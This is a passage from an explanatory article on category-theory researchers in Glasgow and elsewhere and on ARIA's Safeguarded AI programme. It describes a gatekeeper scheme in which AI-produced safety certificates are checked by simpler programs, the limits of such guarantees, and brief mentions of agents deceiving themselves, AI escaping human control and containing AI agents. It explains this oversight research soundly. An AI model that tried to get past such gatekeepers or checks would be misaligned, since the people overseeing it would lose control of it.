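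The proposal depends on identifying states of the world inside the network's vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent information. This is easy for a shifted image, because the designer knows exactly how a shift rearranges the pixels. But there is no such formula for "a person is in danger". The network usually develops its representation of that state during training, so the designer can't identify it in advance.

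A proof about how a system responds to a measurement would leave open whether the measurement is accurate. For example, an engineer can prove that a thermostat switches the heating off whenever its sensor reads above 21 degrees, but the room can still overheat if the sensor sits beside a cold window. The problem is harder in a large neural network, because nobody has labelled which parts of it represent which facts. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to read a particular fact from the network's vectors, but success on test examples is much weaker than a guarantee for every situation.

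Hedges recognised much of this, writing in the post that such a system can be only as safe as its internal model of the world is accurate, and that an agent might systematically deceive itself. People could build the world model by hand, which a programme at the UK research agency ARIA aims partly to do, but Hedges preferred to have the system learn its model by methods with provable accuracy. Either approach would have to solve the identification problem before the guarantee meant much, so the architecture is probably the easier part of the project.

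### What became of the proposals

There is no public sign that anyone built or tested any of the three proposals. The supply-chain simulations were closest to being practical, because much of the software existed. But the only later entry in the CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'supply chains'*, from April 2024, is an essay on how knowledge moves through an economy. Master's argument was only partly proved. Hedges called the third post a pitch and said there was no funding for the work, which would have to start with a study of how preferences relate to the loss that a network minimises.

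The CyberCat Institute's project list doesn't include any of these proposals, though the institute may have unpublished work on them. Its research on pricing algorithms is related to the first proposal, but it began before the post appeared and concerns simpler systems than language models.

Later work has taken up the mathematics more visibly than the safety proposals. Aptwe first ran programs in January 2025. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), which takes a related approach to joining systems together, cites the 2021 Strathclyde paper. *Categories of tagged lenses* (2026), which its author began as a doctoral student in Oxford's quantum group, cites *Fibre optics* and other work by Hedges and their collaborators.

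## Conferences, the Topos Institute and the Safeguarded AI programme

Applied category theorists meet at a few regular conferences, two of which the MSP group hosted in Glasgow. Several attendees later worked on the same AI safety programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

### Two meetings in Glasgow

The Symposium on Compositional Structures (SYCO) is a series of informal meetings that began in Birmingham in September 2018. The second took place at Strathclyde on 17–18 December that year, with Nordvall Forsberg as local organiser. Speakers could present unfinished work, and if there were too many good submissions, the committee could defer some to a later meeting. SYCO had 63 participants, about half of them students.

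Hedges, then at Oxford, attended the two-day symposium. Gavranović, then at the University of Zagreb, gave a talk on generative adversarial networks, databases and automatic differentiation, ten months before starting a PhD at MSP. Zans Mihejevs, then at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, also attended and later co-led Glaive's project for ARIA. David Dalrymple came from Protocol Labs, the company behind the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and later launched ARIA's programme. Dalrymple evidently knew this community years before funding it, though attending the same symposium proves little more than that.

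The fifth international conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT), on 18–22 July 2022, was much larger. Master and Lewis (2023), in *Proceedings Fifth International Conference on Applied Category Theory*, report 97 submissions, of which the committee accepted 59 as talks. The volume contains 24 papers, but publication was optional for accepted work, so a talk's absence from the volume does not indicate its quality. Ten people who use category theory in private companies also spoke.

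Jade Master, then at MSP, chaired the ACT 2022 programme committee with Martha Lewis of Bristol. Five other MSP members sat on it, including Hedges and Capucci, as did Genovese, listed under the University of Pisa.

The group's people kept presenting at the series after it left Glasgow:

| Conference | Contributions from current or former MSP members |
|---|---|
| ACT 2022, Glasgow | Capucci on feedback in open games; Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto on value iteration; Malin Altenmüller and Ross Duncan on graphs drawn on surfaces; a poster by Videla on a server library built from lenses |
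| ACT 2025, Gainesville, Florida | Rischel on convex duality; Rischel with three others on systems that run on a clock |
| ACT 2026, Tallinn | Capucci on three papers with different co-authors; Braithwaite, Hedges and Mihejevs on a programming language and on the type theory behind such languages; Ghani, Nordvall Forsberg and Fish on trees; Gavranović on software for neural networks; Altenmüller and Duncan on matching patterns in graphs |

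The list of talks in *Applied Category Theory 2022* includes a paper by Genovese, Fosco Loregian and Caterina Puca on how people acquire language. Genovese has no paper in ACT 2025's *8th International Conference on Applied Category Theory* or ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks*. These lists don't give employers, so they can't show which papers, if any, were CyberCat's.

Open games were a main topic for the group in 2022, but by 2026 its current and former members were presenting programming languages and methods for checking systems. Hedges and their co-authors demonstrated Polylang, a language in which every function has a forwards and a backwards pass, much like Aptwe. Gavranović's TensorType checks a neural network's operations before the program runs, and allows data to be arranged in a tree instead of a rectangular grid.

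### A summer school and a forum

The Adjoint School, where junior researchers work on a problem with an experienced mentor, usually meets in the week before the ACT conference. Toby St Clere Smithe's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2023), recounts an insight from a 2018 workshop on open games. Smithe, who was studying the brain in a psychology department, noticed that open games had the same abstract structure as predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors.

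Hedges was one of the first two people to take the idea seriously. After a discussion with Hedges and Gavranović at a later SYCO meeting, Smithe proved that "Bayesian updates compose optically", meaning that the updates, which revise beliefs given evidence, can be combined in the same way as the optics used for games and learning.

The other early supporter, Brendan Fong, told Smithe about the 2019 Adjoint School. There Smithe discussed the mathematics of self-maintaining systems with Fong, Gavranović, David Spivak, David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind, and occasionally with Hedges and Dalrymple. Five years later, Dalrymple's programme funded a team that included Spivak, Myers and Libkind. Smithe's research money came through the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley centred on category theory. Smithe eventually moved to Glasgow.

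Between meetings, much of the community's conversation takes place on an online forum, the Category Theory Zulip. Capucci maintains its public archive and invites new members. Master posted the Glasgow call for papers there (*ACT 2022*, 2022), and the conference used the forum as its official chat. Baez also announced the plan to hold the 2026 conference in Tallinn there (*ACT 2026*, 2025). The archive makes the forum useful to historians of the field, but shared membership is weak evidence of collaboration because anyone can ask to join.

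### Joint work with Topos researchers

The clearest link between MSP and Topos is *Organizing Physics with Open Energy-Driven Systems* (2024), a paper by Capucci, then at Strathclyde, and two Topos researchers, Owen Lynch and David Spivak. The paper starts from a similarity between mechanics and machine learning. In both, the gradient of some quantity, such as energy or loss, determines how a system changes. But a gradient is only a list of slopes, so each theory needs a rule for turning slopes into motion, which they call a reaction.

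A weight on a spring shows the difference a reaction makes. In suitable units its energy is ½(q² + p²), where q is its distance from the resting position and p is its momentum. When q = 1 and p = 0, the energy's gradient is (1, 0).

- Gradient descent reverses the gradient, so the state moves in the direction (−1, 0), straight towards the point of lowest energy.
- Hamiltonian mechanics, the standard description of motion without friction, turns a gradient (a, b) into the motion (b, −a). Here that gives (0, −1), at right angles to the gradient. The energy stays the same and the weight keeps bouncing.

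The paper's main contribution is a way to join such systems. A pendulum takes in the position and velocity of its pivot and outputs the position and velocity of its bob, the weight at its end. Gradients travel back from the bob to the pivot. Hanging a second pendulum from the first one's bob gives a double pendulum, whose total energy is the sum of the two parts' energies.

In some other approaches, joining two systems adds constraints that a computer has to solve alongside the equations of motion. This method avoids those constraints because every part has definite inputs and outputs. The result is a parametrised lens, the construction from the cybernetics papers, with the physical state as the parameter.

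The paper's preprint dates from April 2024, and the University of Strathclyde records its publication on 25 September 2025. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) cites the paper as its closest predecessor and treats similar systems in discrete time, though neither framework contains the other.

Two later projects also had authors from both circles. At ACT 2025, Rischel, still an MSP student, presented joint work with Lynch, Myers and Sam Staton of Oxford. At ACT 2026, Capucci and Myers had a joint paper on safety checks.

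Lynch also visited MSP on 9–13 February 2026. MSP lists several visitors a year and gives only the dates of this visit, so it is evidence of contact but not of a joint project. There is no public agreement between Topos and either MSP or CyberCat. The nearest thing is Topos's sponsorship of ACT 2022, which had six sponsors. The US Air Force funded Lynch and Spivak's part of the physics paper, so even that collaboration does not seem to have had a shared grant.

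### What ARIA set out to fund

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024. Its original aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. For a power grid, the work would go roughly like this:

1. People, perhaps with AI's help, write a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings.
2. They write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
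3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid and produces a certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in the model.
4. A much simpler program checks the certificate. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it.

Category theory is used in the first step. Engineers describe power lines with differential equations, random failures with Markov processes and computer networks with other methods, and a model of the whole grid has to combine these methods. As with Hedges's proposal for built-in preferences, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

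ARIA gave separate grants for the theory. By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. These four have the closest ties to MSP and Topos:

| Project | Led by | Purpose | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | A common framework for modelling systems | Active |
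| Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Matteo Capucci, independent researcher | A logic for stating and comparing facts about those systems | Active |
| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glaive | A programming language that can express categorical ideas directly | Closed |
| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Southampton and Heriot-Watt, and Robert Atkey, Strathclyde | A logic of degrees for checking machine learning | Active |

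Myers's grant led to the UK branch of Topos. Baez reported that Myers, Libkind and Lynch were moving to Britain to work there. Only the project with Atkey has a leader on MSP's current staff. Videla and Braithwaite were on Glaive's team. Baez lists Hedges and Ghani among Glaive's people, but neither appears in the project description he quotes.

### The systems theory and what the projects have produced

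Double categorical systems theory studies both how systems are joined, as when an engineer connects a boiler to a radiator, and how they are compared, as when a simplified model of the boiler stands in for a detailed one. The theory requires that joining faithful simplifications of the parts gives a faithful simplification of the whole. It leaves open what a "system" is, so it can cover both differential equations and computer programs. Its newer form is the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. David Corfield, a philosopher whom ARIA also funds, put DOTS at the centre of the programme's approach in *Category-theoretic systems theory* (2025).

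Myers and Libkind set out the basic theory in their 2025 paper. Myers and Capucci's paper for ACT 2026 applies related ideas to safety, using a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose a boiler guarantees water at 60 to 70 degrees as long as its supply is between 5 and 20 degrees, and a radiator is safe as long as its water is between 50 and 75 degrees. The boiler's guarantee falls within the radiator's assumption, so an engineer can connect them and conclude, without analysing the pair from scratch, that the radiator is safe whenever the boiler's supply is between 5 and 20 degrees.

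Myers and Capucci treat systems as lenses and make this kind of argument work for several types of system, including control systems described by differential equations. For those they use Lyapunov functions, which behave like energy in a system with friction and show that the system will settle down. Their joint work is the most concrete sign that two of the separate grants had become one effort, and it is relevant to the problem of local safety that Master raised in 2023. It is still a mathematical framework, and a long way from being used to verify a power grid.

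Glaive was meant to develop a type theory in which programmers could write categorical constructions that existing languages can't express. Polylang seems closely related, since Braithwaite and Mihejevs, who wrote it with Hedges, both worked on Glaive. But Hedges was not on Glaive's ARIA team, and the conference abstract doesn't credit the grant, so Polylang may not be a product of Glaive. ARIA lists Glaive as closed but doesn't say whether it finished as planned.

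The quantitative logic project replaces "true" and "false" with degrees. A normal specification might require a drone to stay ten metres from people. A quantitative one can also express how close the drone came to breaking the rule, which is more useful for a system that learns by small corrections. Capucci says he is a collaborator on the project and that its budget is more than £500,000, compared with more than £120,000 for his own project. ARIA's list includes no budgets, and no results from either project.

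### How the programme changed

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems to use these tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every team bidding for the work.

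The change also affected the theorists. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, all but a few teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could now work on whatever they liked. The remaining parts were software for programming with categories, DOTS, and some example applications, one of which Master was to build. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of how it all worked by September 2026. Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for errors. Most of the theory projects were still active nine months later, so the teams evidently kept their funding for some time after losing their place in the central plan.

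Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools. It also gives up much of the original political aim. ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, but Ammann judged that countries were unlikely to agree on this in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and designs that come with proofs of correctness.

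The plan still calls categories and diagrams its "bet" for combining different kinds of model, but most of the new money is going to computer security. By December 2026, ARIA had announced eight projects on its *Safeguarded AI* page, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so the theorists have about a year to show that their framework is useful to the people doing this work.

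### Symbolica and the question of who gains

Private funding has been less predictable. In his February 2025 post, Baez described Symbolica as a "cautionary tale". George Morgan left Tesla to found the company and raised $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla. His first approach used hypergraphs, networks in which one link can connect many points. Then Gavranović, Paul Lessard and four others wrote a position paper arguing that category theory could describe all neural network architectures. Khosla liked the new direction and invested another $30 million. At Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion, Morgan hired more category theorists, including Ghani.

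Morgan still preferred hypergraphs, and after several disagreements he fired some of the category theorists. Another resigned. Baez doesn't name them, so his account doesn't show whether Ghani or Gavranović was among them, or how either left. Those involved had signed nondisclosure agreements, which makes the story hard to check. Baez concluded that someone who gets rich from your idea may then be able to fire you.

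More broadly, Baez avoids working on AI partly because he thinks it mainly makes "rich and powerful people richer and more powerful". In the comments, the mathematician Tom Leinster was also suspicious of ARIA, which he found full of management jargon and apparently linked to the military and intelligence world. Corfield replied that he had seen nothing troubling and that the work had mostly been "great fun". Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, admired Dalrymple for planning for AI that could escape human control, when much other safety work dealt with short-term problems.

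Corfield was well placed to describe the work, but ARIA was also paying him, and his answer doesn't settle who will use the results. Baez was glad that Britain was funding safeguarded AI and thought good mathematicians would improve its chances, but he remained pessimistic because companies were racing ahead regardless.

ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, so no single investor would own them as Khosla and Morgan owned a stake in Symbolica. Dalrymple also expects frontier AI companies to use the tools to train more capable models, which he calls a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more valuable. Someone who shares Baez's worry would see this as a reason for concern as well as a benefit, because the companies already furthest ahead may be best able to use the mathematics.
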